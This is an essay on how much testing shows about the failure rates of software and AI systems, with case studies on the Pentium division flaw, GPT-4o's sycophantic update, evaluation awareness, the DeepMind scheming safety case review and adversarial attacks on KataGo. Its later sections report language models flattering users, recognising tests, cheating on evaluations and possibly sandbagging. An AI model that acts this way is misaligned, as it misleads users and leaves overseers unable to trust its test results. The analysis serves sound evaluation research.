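A fault that shows up once in a thousand hours has practically no chance of escaping a million hours of testing. One that shows up once in a billion hours almost certainly escapes, but it adds only 10⁻⁹ per hour to the failure rate. The worst faults lie in between. A fault with rate *r* escapes a test of length *t* with probability e^(−*rt*), so it adds *r*e^(−*rt*) to the failure rate on average. The derivative of this with respect to *r* is e^(−*rt*)(1 − *rt*), which is zero when *r* = 1/*t*, so the fault that adds the most is one that would show up about once during the test. It has a 37% chance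 of escaping and adds 1/(e*t*) on average, where e is about 2.718, so *N* faults can add at most *N*/(e*t*) on average.

With 1,000 faults and a million hours of testing, the bound is 1,000/(2.718 × 1,000,000), or about 0.00037 failures an hour. That is one failure every 2,700 hours, or a little less than four months of continuous running. If the program had run for the same million hours without failing, the rule of three would have supported a rate below 0.000003 an hour, more than a hundred times lower. A program that has had many bugs fixed deserves much less trust than one that never showed any, even if neither has a known bug today.

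Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) also derived a limit of this kind in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, starting from how mass-market software evolves from release to release. They acknowledge in the preface that the paper overlaps significantly with an earlier one.

The bound describes the worst case, in which every fault has the same rate and that rate is the worst possible one for the length of the test. The rates of real faults vary widely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with records from several real programs, including the software of a telephone exchange, and concluded that it is usually too pessimistic, but by less than a factor of ten. Some programs did worse than the bound for a while. Bishop and Bloomfield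 think this happened when people began using the software in new ways.

Whatever the mix of failure rates, testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, so further testing improves reliability less and less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. By its fortieth failure, it had run for 6,380 units of time, and the expected time to the next failure was 289 units. By its 130th failure, the total running time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from an experiment on another program and calculated that the program would reach the standard for aircraft after 23 repairs, but that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

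The derivation assumes that developers repair a fault as soon as it causes a failure and that a repair leaves the other faults as they were. If a fault has to cause five failures before developers can diagnose it, the bound becomes roughly five times higher. A repair that introduces a new fault matters less in the long run, because later testing can expose that fault. The second assumption is doubtful for a neural network. Developers usually correct its behaviour by training it further, which adjusts many of its numbers at once and may alter behaviour they had already tested.

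### What has to be true of the tests

All these results need tests that are independent of each other, inputs that resemble real use, and a correct oracle.

An evaluation with a thousand tasks may contain far fewer than a thousand independent tests. If its writers made the tasks by changing the names and numbers in twenty templates, and a model tends to do equally well or badly on all the tasks from one template, the evaluation has closer to twenty independent tests. A perfect score then supports a claim that the failure rate is below roughly 15%, rather than below 0.3%.

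Daniels and Tudor think this assumption fails for most software. One of their examples is a program that counts its own runs in a 16-bit number and fails when the count returns to zero. It works 65,535 times and is then certain to fail on the next run. Another example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If someone had started it on 1 March 2016, it would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Daniels and Tudor also object to treating a million copies that each run for an hour as equivalent to one copy that runs for a million hours, since all the copies could share a fault that appears only in the second hour.

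These are good objections to careless sampling, but they don't refute the statistics, because 1,460 consecutive days that all avoid 29 February are not a random sample of dates. A tester who set the program's clock to a random date before each run could expect to hit the leap day about once in 1,461 runs. But the tester would have to suspect that the date matters, and nobody can list everything that a program's behaviour depends on. Separate conversations with a language model come closer to independent trials, if the model starts each one afresh. An agent that keeps notes and works for weeks is more like the program with the counter.

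The second assumption, that test inputs resemble real use, fails often and in several ways. The third, that the oracle is correct, matters more as tests become easier to run. The company with a billion queries a day could collect three billion answers in three days and, if all of them were right, support a failure probability below one in a billion. But a person or a program would have to judge every answer. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, a clean record supports a bound twice as high, 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. If it never detects some kind of failure, such as a subtle error in code that looks fine to the grader, then clean results are no evidence about that kind, however many there are.

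Finally, the record applies to the version that people tested. Daniels and Tudor point out that the count has to start again after a change to the software, unless there is a good argument that the change doesn't affect the earlier results.

### Evidence from before the test

Before the first test, a system's developers already know how they built it, how their earlier products turned out and perhaps what an analysis of its design has shown. If that knowledge justifies confidence in the system, a modest run of passed tests might be enough to complete the case for it.

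Littlewood and Strigini imagined an assessor who wants to be 50% confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, the assessor had to give the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test in order to reach 50% after it passed. In another, the starting figure was 49.9%. Nearly all of the final confidence came from what the assessor believed before the test.

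Such a prior needs its own evidence. Suppose a company has used the same method for ten earlier products and all ten turned out well enough. If we start with a uniform prior about the method and treat the new product as another of the same kind, the chance that it also turns out well is 11 in 12. That leaves about an 8% chance of a bad product, and the new one may differ from the others in a way that matters. Littlewood and Strigini found that adding a long clean test to such a record helps, but not dramatically.

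Another difficulty is that hardly anyone can state a full prior. An engineer may be willing to say "I'm 99% sure that this fails less than once in 2,000 demands" but not how the 99% is spread over the failure rates below that, or how high the rate could be in the remaining 1%. Bishop and colleagues take the one statement the engineer can make and look for the most pessimistic prior consistent with it, an approach now known as conservative Bayesian inference.

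If we are 99% sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 2,000, the most pessimistic prior gives a 99% probability that it fails at exactly that rate and a 1% probability that it always fails. Before any testing, the chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0105. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% of doubt, so being 99% sure of a much lower failure rate would hardly reduce it.

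A single pass rules out a system that always fails. After 50 passes, the 1% of doubt leaves the highest chance of failure if it is all placed on a system that fails about once in 50 demands. Such a system fails often enough to matter but has a fair chance of passing all 50 tests. The worst fault in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound has the same property. A system that fails this often passes all 50 tests only about 36% of the time, so the passes reduce the doubt, and the chance of failure on the next demand falls to 0.000573. A uniform prior would have given 1/52, or 0.019, more than thirty times higher.

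A manuscript version of the paper, *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability*, tabulates the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand for several degrees of prior belief that the system fails less than once in 2,000. Some of the results, rounded, are:

| Clean demands | 90% sure beforehand | 99% sure beforehand | 99% sure, including a 50% chance of no faults at all |
|---|---|---|---|
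| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 | 0.00060 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 |

In the two middle columns, the figure can't fall below 0.0005 no matter how many tests the system passes, because the engineer stated no belief about how much better than that the system might be. Someone with a uniform prior would get a lower figure than this engineer after about 2,000 demands without a failure. So the method helps most when there are few tests, and it can't support a claim much stronger than the one a person was already prepared to make.

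The floor doesn't apply to the last column because the engineer also thinks the system may have no faults. Rushby explains that a perfect system never fails, so even if every imperfect system failed constantly, the chance of failure on the next demand couldn't exceed the chance that the system is imperfect. The possibility of no faults also means that *N* in the repair bound can be less than one, as when there is a 1% chance of one fault and a 99% chance of none. According to *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, such a program can have a high chance of running for any length of time without failing, which no amount of testing could otherwise establish.

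Testing alone raises confidence that a system is perfect only slowly. An engineer who is 99% sure of the one-in-2,000 claim and 10% sure that the system has no faults can raise the 10% to only about 15% after a thousand demands without a failure. The belief that a system has no faults therefore has to come mostly from other evidence. Bishop and colleagues think this belief is most natural for a system with a very simple job, a very simple design and some formal verification, which is a machine-checked proof that the system meets its specification. They contrast this with a system that an expert knows is too complex to be correct. A short program that shuts down a reactor may belong to the first group, but a language model with billions of numbers and no complete specification of what it should do clearly belongs to the second, so its developers can use only the columns that have a floor.

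Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say they never set a fixed limit on what anyone can claim for software, although some readers of the 1990s work thought they had, typically at 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system, the budget and what people already know about similar systems. Cheaper computing had moved it by letting testers simulate far more use, but doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then became the main constraint. They still thought their basic message was right. Meanwhile, requirements had grown stricter. The designers of a proposed British reactor wanted a protection system that fails at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement at Sizewell B. Littlewood and Strigini were most disappointed that the industry had not kept the records that would justify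 a strong prior. For instance, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that someone had "proved" about a program later turned out to be false.

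## What if the tests do not resemble real use?

The rule of three works only if testers choose each kind of input in the same proportion as it occurs in real use. Those proportions are called the system's operational profile.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 with a chatbot is about drug doses, and the chatbot gives bad advice in 10% of those and never in any others. Its failure probability is 0.0001 × 0.1, or one in 100,000. Then a chain of pharmacies puts the chatbot on its website, and dose questions grow to 1% of all conversations. The failure probability is now 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, which is a hundred times higher even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

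In general, if a share *u*₁ of use is of the first kind and the system fails on a fraction *f*₁ of those inputs, and so on for the other kinds, the failure probability is

*p* = *u*₁*f*₁ + *u*₂*f*₂ + *u*₃*f*₃ + …

Developers can lower the failure rates by repairing faults. The shares depend mostly on the users, who can change them without telling anyone.

Even a sound test can therefore go out of date. If the developers had tried the chatbot on 30,000 ordinary conversations before the pharmacies arrived, it would have had a 74% chance of passing them all. If it had, the developers could have used the rule of three to claim a failure probability below one in 10,000. That claim would have been true until the pharmacies arrived, when the failure probability rose to ten times that limit.

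Developers can allow for such a change if they know how large it might be. If no kind of input becomes more than *k* times as common as it was in the tests, no term in the sum grows more than *k*-fold, and neither does the total. After *n* clean tests, the limit on the failure rate is then 3*k*/*n* instead of 3/*n*. Dose questions became a hundred times as common, so the 30,000 conversations support only the claim that fewer than one in 100 will fail. This assumes that questions of each kind stay as difficult as they were in the tests. If the tests left out some kind of input altogether, no value of *k* is large enough, and the tests provide no evidence about that kind.

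Thirty questions about drug doses would have been more useful than the 30,000 conversations, because the chatbot had only about a 4% chance of answering all thirty safely. Developers who test each kind of input separately can also recalculate *p* whenever use changes. But they have to think of each kind themselves, and they can miss one as easily as a software tester can forget to test 29 February.

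### The Pentium's wrong divisions

In 1994 Intel estimated that a flaw in its Pentium processor would give an average spreadsheet user a wrong answer once every 27,000 years. IBM estimated that the same flaw would do so once every 24 days.

The Pentium divided numbers two binary digits at a time and chose each step from a table with 2,048 entries. As Ken Shirriff explains in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), five entries that should have been 2 were 0. The method tolerates a slightly wrong choice, because the next step can compensate, but it can't recover from a 0 in place of a 2. Few divisions come near a bad entry. In *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (1997), Alan Edelman calls the flaw "an easy mistake to make, and a difficult one to catch". He proves that a division can reach a bad entry only from the entry directly below it, and only if the divisor has six ones in a row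 at a particular place in its binary form.

Intel's testers found the Pentium's division flaw in mid-1994, when the chip was already on sale, and the company quietly corrected the design. That October Thomas Nicely, a professor of number theory, found the flaw again when his Pentium gave a wrong value for 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441.

Intel defended its estimate in a 31-page paper, Sharangpani and Barton's *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor* (1994). The company assumed that every pattern of binary digits was equally likely in both numbers, which gives one wrong answer in nine billion divisions. It also assumed that a spreadsheet user does 1,000 divisions a day. (Those figures actually give a little under 25,000 years.)

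IBM Research (1994) objected that people don't divide random patterns. People often divide by the result of an earlier calculation, such as 4.1 − 1.1. A computer can't store 4.1 or 1.1 exactly in binary, so it may get a number just below 3, which has a long string of ones in binary. Those are the divisors that can trigger the flaw. IBM's researchers did simple arithmetic on random decimal amounts and found that between about one in 2,000 and one in 200 of the results were dangerous divisors. They took one in 1,000 as typical and estimated that such a divisor gives a wrong answer for one in 100,000 of the numbers it divides. Together, these rates give one error in 100 million divisions. They also assumed that a user's spreadsheet spends 15 minutes a day calculating, at nearly 4,700 divisions a second, or 4.2 million a day.

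IBM's estimate of the error rate is 90 times Intel's, but its estimate of the number of divisions is 4,200 times Intel's. The two companies therefore disagreed mostly about how much people use the chip, and less about which numbers they divide.

Linley Gwennap, in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (1994), disputed both of IBM's assumptions. Most numbers in ordinary calculations are whole numbers, which can't trigger the flaw directly. A spreadsheet also mostly repeats the same divisions when it recalculates, so a chip that got them right once will get them right again. Gwennap considered IBM's error rate an extreme upper limit and Intel's estimate of 27,000 years between errors perhaps a bit long but reasonable. He also noted that IBM sold competing chips. But he calculated that even at Intel's error rate, some people would encounter the flaw quite soon.

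| User | Chance of error per division | Divisions a day | Average time to an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet user, according to Intel | 1 in 9 billion | 1,000 | 27,000 years |
| Spreadsheet user, according to IBM Research | 1 in 100 million | 4.2 million | 24 days |
| Engineer running simulations, according to Gwennap | 1 in 9 billion | 100 million | 3 months |
| Mathematician with a specialised problem, according to Gwennap | 1 in 9 billion | 9 billion | 1 day |

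The error rate for a single chip also varies roughly ten-million-fold depending on the program. Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt found that it ranged from one in 40 billion divisions for perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable programs, according to Stanford University News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*.

Gwennap reports that Intel ran more than a trillion test divisions and that the results agreed with its error rate. Another trillion would have made that rate more precise for random numbers, but would not have made it a better estimate of how often errors occur in spreadsheets.

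It is hard to say whose estimate was closer to the truth for ordinary users. Gwennap argued that many more people would have noticed errors if IBM were right, but this is weak evidence because the chip gave no warning of an error and more than 80% of the errors came after the sixth digit. *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug*, from the makers of the mathematics program Mathematica, gives a better reason to doubt IBM's figure. It reports that the large set of tests they run on every version had never hit the flaw naturally. Edelman thinks it may be infeasible to work out the risk to all users.

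There were better ways to look for the flaw than random division. Edelman recommends a test program by the mathematician William Kahan that concentrates on numbers at and near the boundaries of the table. But Pratt warned that engineers who believed a division could never reach the missing entries would not have tried to write a test for them. Such a mistaken belief can lead people to leave the same case out of both the design and the tests.

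IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel agreed to replace the chip for every customer. Shirriff puts the cost at $475 million.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

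OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company normally makes before releasing an update. Staff test the model on problems in mathematics, coding and conversation, and run safety evaluations that mostly concern harm by malicious users. Experts spend time talking to it. Finally, a small number of real users get the new version in an A/B test, and OpenAI compares their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those of people using the old version.

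This update generally did well in offline evaluations, which are run without real users, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results over their impressions.

OpenAI describes a change in the operational profile as part of the background. People were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, and the company had not made this use a main concern. In the sum, the share of personal advice had grown, but the tests did little to examine how the model failed at it.

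But this doesn't explain the A/B test, whose inputs did resemble real use because they came from real users asking their own questions. The weak part was the oracle, because OpenAI took users' approval as a sign that the answers were good, and people often approve of flattery. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, and OpenAI lists the same ratings among the measures it uses in A/B tests. So OpenAI was partly judging the model by something it had already trained the model to increase.

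After the full release, OpenAI saw within about two days of monitoring that something was wrong. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

### Systems that react to being tested

The Pentium gave the same answer to a division whether a tester or a customer ran it. A system that can distinguish tests from real use may fail at a different rate in each. Besides copying the right mix of inputs, its testers have to make a test that the system can't distinguish from real use, or find a way to observe the system in real use.

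Volkswagen deliberately built cars that behaved differently in tests than on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. In such a test the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds without any need for steering. The software looked for signs like these and ran the pollution controls fully when it found them. On the road it made the controls less effective, and the agency said the cars then emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

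Repeating the laboratory test would have produced more passes. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference between laboratory and road emissions a year earlier by fitting cars with portable emissions equipment and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both met the limit in the laboratory.

A language model may learn to recognise when it is probably being tested, even if nobody intended it to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and have measured it in several ways.

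One way to find out whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and had models judge how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that given a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen piece of real use, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

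A model that can answer this question might never think of it unprompted, so researchers also count how often a model raises the subject by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, according to its system card, the report Anthropic published with the model in September 2025. The model may have recognised tests more often than this, because it could do so without writing about it.

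Neither figure shows whether recognising a test changes what a model does. To find out, Anthropic's researchers weakened the patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with this recognition. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which suggests that the original results were partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested.

Suppose a model recognises a fraction *a* of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at a rate *f* in the other tests and in all real use. The measured failure rate will be (1 − *a*)*f*. If *a* is 13%, the real rate is only about 15% higher than the measured one, a small difference. If *a* is 90%, the real rate is ten times higher, and after *n* clean tests the upper limit on the real failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*. If the model recognises every test, a clean record is no evidence about its behaviour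 in use. These are worst cases, since a model that recognises tests but behaves no differently in them is as easy to evaluate as one that never recognises them.

The problem may be getting worse. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, said in July 2026 that models were starting to cheat more on evaluations and to learn when they were being evaluated, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

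Making tests more like real work would help, but it can conflict with other things testers need. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of testing whether a model can discover software vulnerabilities. If testers give the model internet access, it may look up an already published vulnerability instead of discovering one, but if they cut off its access, the test no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers can go online.

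### A safety case built on failed tests

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the model was safe enough for a stated use. They considered the danger of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They argued that even if Gemini 2.5 Pro had such goals, it couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. To do so, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of the circumstances in which people are using it. As evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't meet these conditions, they cited its poor performance on five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

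Stephen Barrett and colleagues examined this argument from outside DeepMind in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. One was Robin Bloomfield, who with Peter Bishop derived the limit on the failure rate of repaired programs.

Some of Barrett and colleagues' objections are about coverage. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness evaluations follow the same pattern, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so they count about three distinct tests instead of eleven. The evaluations also mostly examined the model alone and in single sessions. In real use, other software may give it documents, tools and memory that lasts between sessions, so it could gain situational awareness that it didn't show in the tests. The safety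 case didn't specify which employees would use the model, what they would use it for or how anyone would oversee it, which makes it hard to say what a realistic test would be.

Another objection applies however many evaluations there are. A model that understands its situation might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A poor score on a test of situational awareness therefore shows that the model lacks that awareness only if it isn't sandbagging. But the simplest reason to think it isn't sandbagging would be that it lacks situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the safety case "assumes the very capability absence it is trying to demonstrate".

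DeepMind could not answer that the model has no reason to hide its abilities, because the safety case is supposed to hold even if the model has bad goals. The scores still provide some evidence, because a model could be aware enough to alter a configuration file without being able to recognise a test, see why a low score would help it and fail convincingly. They are evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro is not a model like this, but weak evidence that it is not a more capable one. The reviewers similarly find moderate support for the claim that it doesn't reliably show the behaviours DeepMind tested for, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use.

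DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft. According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind's original paper listed sandbagging and evaluation awareness as possible weaknesses but maintained that the safety case would hold in the near future. The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it mainly as research. They judged it by the stricter standard of a deployment decision and say its gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

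They fault DeepMind for offering no argument that would rule out sandbagging. DeepMind had not examined the model's internal workings or used techniques to draw out abilities that a model doesn't readily show. Either could have provided evidence that depends less on whether the model was trying. Developers would also need to renew such evidence regularly, because situational awareness makes an AI assistant more useful and they are working to give their models more of it.

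## What changes when someone, or the AI itself, is looking for the flaw?

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a billion. That is rare enough for most purposes if users aren't trying to get such advice. But someone who wants it can find it much sooner by trying different wordings and noticing which ones come close. Once he finds a wording that works, he can reuse it to make the chatbot fail whenever he wants.

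When inputs arrive by chance, the danger from a flaw depends on how often a bad input occurs. An adversary can supply a bad input deliberately, so the danger then depends on whether one exists and how much it costs to find. The OpenBSD crash probably never happened in 27 years of ordinary use, but a search costing less than $20,000 found it.

An adversary also makes the limit of 3*k*/*n* useless. That limit allows for inputs becoming up to *k* times as common as they were in *n* clean tests, but someone who has found a bad input can send it every time, so *k* could be a million or a billion.

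A failed attack is better evidence than an ordinary passed test. If skilled testers spend six months trying to break a system and can't, an attacker of similar skill who has only a week will probably fail too. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the testers searched and the resources they used, and hardly at all on the number of inputs they tried. Their failure proves little about an attacker with a new method.

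### Paddy and Brian

Defenders can search for flaws too, and they often have far more money than the attackers. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) uses a small calculation to explain why greater resources may not be enough to protect them.

A large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and each one shows up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has to find the bugs before Paddy does. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

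One of the million bugs shows up every 1,000 hours on average, so Paddy finds about one a year. Brian has 10,000 times as many hours and finds about 10,000. The chance that he has found any particular bug, including Paddy's, is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%.

Anderson gives these last two figures as 100,000 bugs and 10%, both ten times too high. They would be roughly right if Brian had 100 million hours, so a zero may be missing from one of the inputs. The mistake doesn't weaken the argument, because the correct figures are worse for Brian. In Anderson's account, Brian finds Paddy's bug after ten years, but the stated inputs give him only about a one in ten chance of finding it by then. Paddy will meanwhile have found about nine more, and he needs only one that Brian has missed. To be 95% sure of finding Paddy's first bug within a year, Brian would need three billion hours, three million times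 as many as Paddy spent.

Anderson considers what might help Brian. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers to keep finding one a year, but Brian's chance of having found the same one is still 1%. A single repair might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler prevents a common kind of overflow. Or the designers could make the part that security depends on so small that people can find all its bugs. If that part had ten bugs, Paddy would need 100,000 years on average to find one by himself. Anderson didn't expect the big software companies to do this soon, because it would make work harder for the developers who write applications for them.

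The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that all bugs are very hard to find, and equally so. Suppose the product has only 1,000 bugs, each of which shows up once in a million hours. Together they still show up once every 1,000 hours, so the product is exactly as reliable as before and Paddy still finds one bug a year. But now a bug has only about one chance in 22,000 of escaping Brian's 10 million hours, so he has almost certainly found Paddy's. Users who measured only how often the product failed couldn't tell whether its vulnerabilities were so dense that Brian's work was nearly useless or sparse enough for it to be effective.

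Cheap AI search gives both men more hours. If there are *N* bugs, each showing up at a rate of *r* per hour, and Paddy searches for *a* hours and Brian for *d*, the expected number of bugs that Paddy knows and Brian doesn't is

*N*(1 − e^(−*ra*))e^(−*rd*).

With Anderson's inputs, that is about one bug after a year. It rises to nine if both men get ten times as many hours, and to 37 with a hundred times as many. With a thousand times as many, it drops to 0.05, because Brian has then found nearly every bug. In this model, more searching by both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender, provided Brian repairs each bug as soon as he finds it. The record of 2026 gives some reason to doubt that repairs happen so quickly, since Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the vulnerabilities it had reported.

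### A Go champion that loses to a bad player

The best-studied real case of an adversary searching a neural network for flaws comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo is a free program that plays Go far better than any human. Its neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, learned mostly from games against itself. The program looks ahead before each move, and it plays better the more positions it examines. Examining about 64 positions per move is enough to make it superhuman.

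Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another network purely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with an early, weak version and moving on to stronger ones, and learned only from its own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and trained another attacker against the repaired version.

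This time the attacker learned a different trick. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't detect the danger in time and lost the entire ring. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

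Yet the attacker plays Go badly, and amateurs can beat it. Its trick also worked on other superhuman programs it had never trained against, and human experts learned to use the trick without a computer's help.

KataGo's many wins were good evidence of how it plays against strong opponents. Such opponents seldom produce these rings, so few appeared in the games KataGo played against itself in training. More games like these would not have exposed the weakness, just as more random divisions would not have exposed Intel's flaw.

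### Three repairs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair KataGo's weakness to the ring trick. They expected Go to be an easy case because the attacker can make only legal moves, KataGo is already much better than people, and a person who has seen the trick can explain to a beginner how to avoid it.

KataGo's developer began the first repair in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games from positions with rings. The repaired program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, using 8% as much computing as the defence, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They also trained an attacker that found a different flaw. KataGo would give away two stones, expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position would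 forbid the recapture. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the new attacks to the training games. Tseng and colleagues trained yet another attacker, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version.

The second repair was to train a defender against the latest attacker, then an attacker against the latest defender, and to repeat this nine times. Each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained against. But the last attacker won 42% of its games against the last defender, even when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker, which had not trained against the intermediate defenders, won 81% of its games when the defender examined 512 positions per move. Training this attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. It won only 4% of its games when the defender examined 4,096 positions,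 so the repair made an attack harder.

The third repair replaced the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which works outwards from small patches of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a rule that works locally but fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a transformer, the type of network used in language models, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players but still lost to the ring trick.

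| Version attacked | Positions examined per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before training on rings | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same version | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

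The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same experiments.

The first two repairs passed the test a developer would naturally try first, replaying the known attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. But rings come in many varieties, differing in size and in the stones inside them, and a network that has learned to handle one variety may fail on another, even though people can hardly see why the difference should matter. Replaying old attacks therefore shows only that the network has learned those examples, so developers need new attacks to test whether it has learned anything more general.

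The attackers could play as many games as they liked against a copy that never changed, advantages that a real attacker might lack. A company that runs its model on its own servers can limit how often people query it, watch for suspicious patterns and update the model during an attack. Tseng and colleagues mention such defences as a possible way forward. They also think a Go program might become fully robust if it could train against enough different attacks. In their nine rounds, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

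KataGo's volunteers have since begun switching the main training run to transformers. The switch started in August 2026, and by mid-September KataGo's training site described the run as fast and healthy. The new networks are stronger, but the site bases its strength ratings on about two million games in which KataGo's networks play each other, and warns that this may inflate the ratings slightly. Such games can't show whether the new networks would survive an opponent trained to beat them, and the transformer in the 2024 experiment gives reason to doubt that they would. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* is a little more encouraging, since it reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer parts defended better against the ring attacker than a purely convolutional one. The natural next step is to train a new attacker against KataGo's current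 network.

Safeguards for language models have a similar history. Several did well against a fixed set of attacks but badly once testers studied the specific safeguard and adapted their attacks to it.

### Does training have an adversary in it?

The Go attacker was outside the system it attacked, but Yudkowsky also expects a capable system to find flaws by itself as it searches for ways to reach its goal.

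Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that this relies on an assumption from computer security that doesn't hold for training. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers study it and concentrate on the remaining 1%, and soon it blocks almost none. But if a training method produces an AI with decent values 99% of the time, it will go on doing so, because the training process just adjusts the network's numbers by a fixed rule and involves no search for a way around the developers' method.

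Pope accepted that users can be adversaries. In 2023, ChatGPT behaved well in the vast majority of ordinary conversations and failed quickly against a clever user. But ChatGPT itself wasn't trying to defeat its own rules, and it didn't steer harmless conversations towards situations where it could break them.

Pope also thought that an AI could have good values without resisting every possible attack. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make any decent person act badly, but we don't conclude that nobody is decent. He thought the important question was whether a person or an AI moves towards such situations or away from them. In a hypothetical scenario Pope wrote, GPT-4 usually said it would alert the staff to an attempt to manipulate it. This is weak support at best, because a model may describe a sensible response without carrying it out.

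One reader answered that security differs from ordinary engineering because something on the other side is "thinking back", and that in AI this is the system itself. A safety method that depends on the system never thinking about it may fail once the system does. Pope replied that the laws governing training don't think back. He agreed that a misaligned AI would, and that developers who had already created one would need the habits of security. He wanted research to focus on not creating one, and thought that large language models had already brought enormous progress because they are much better at inferring what people mean from limited instructions.

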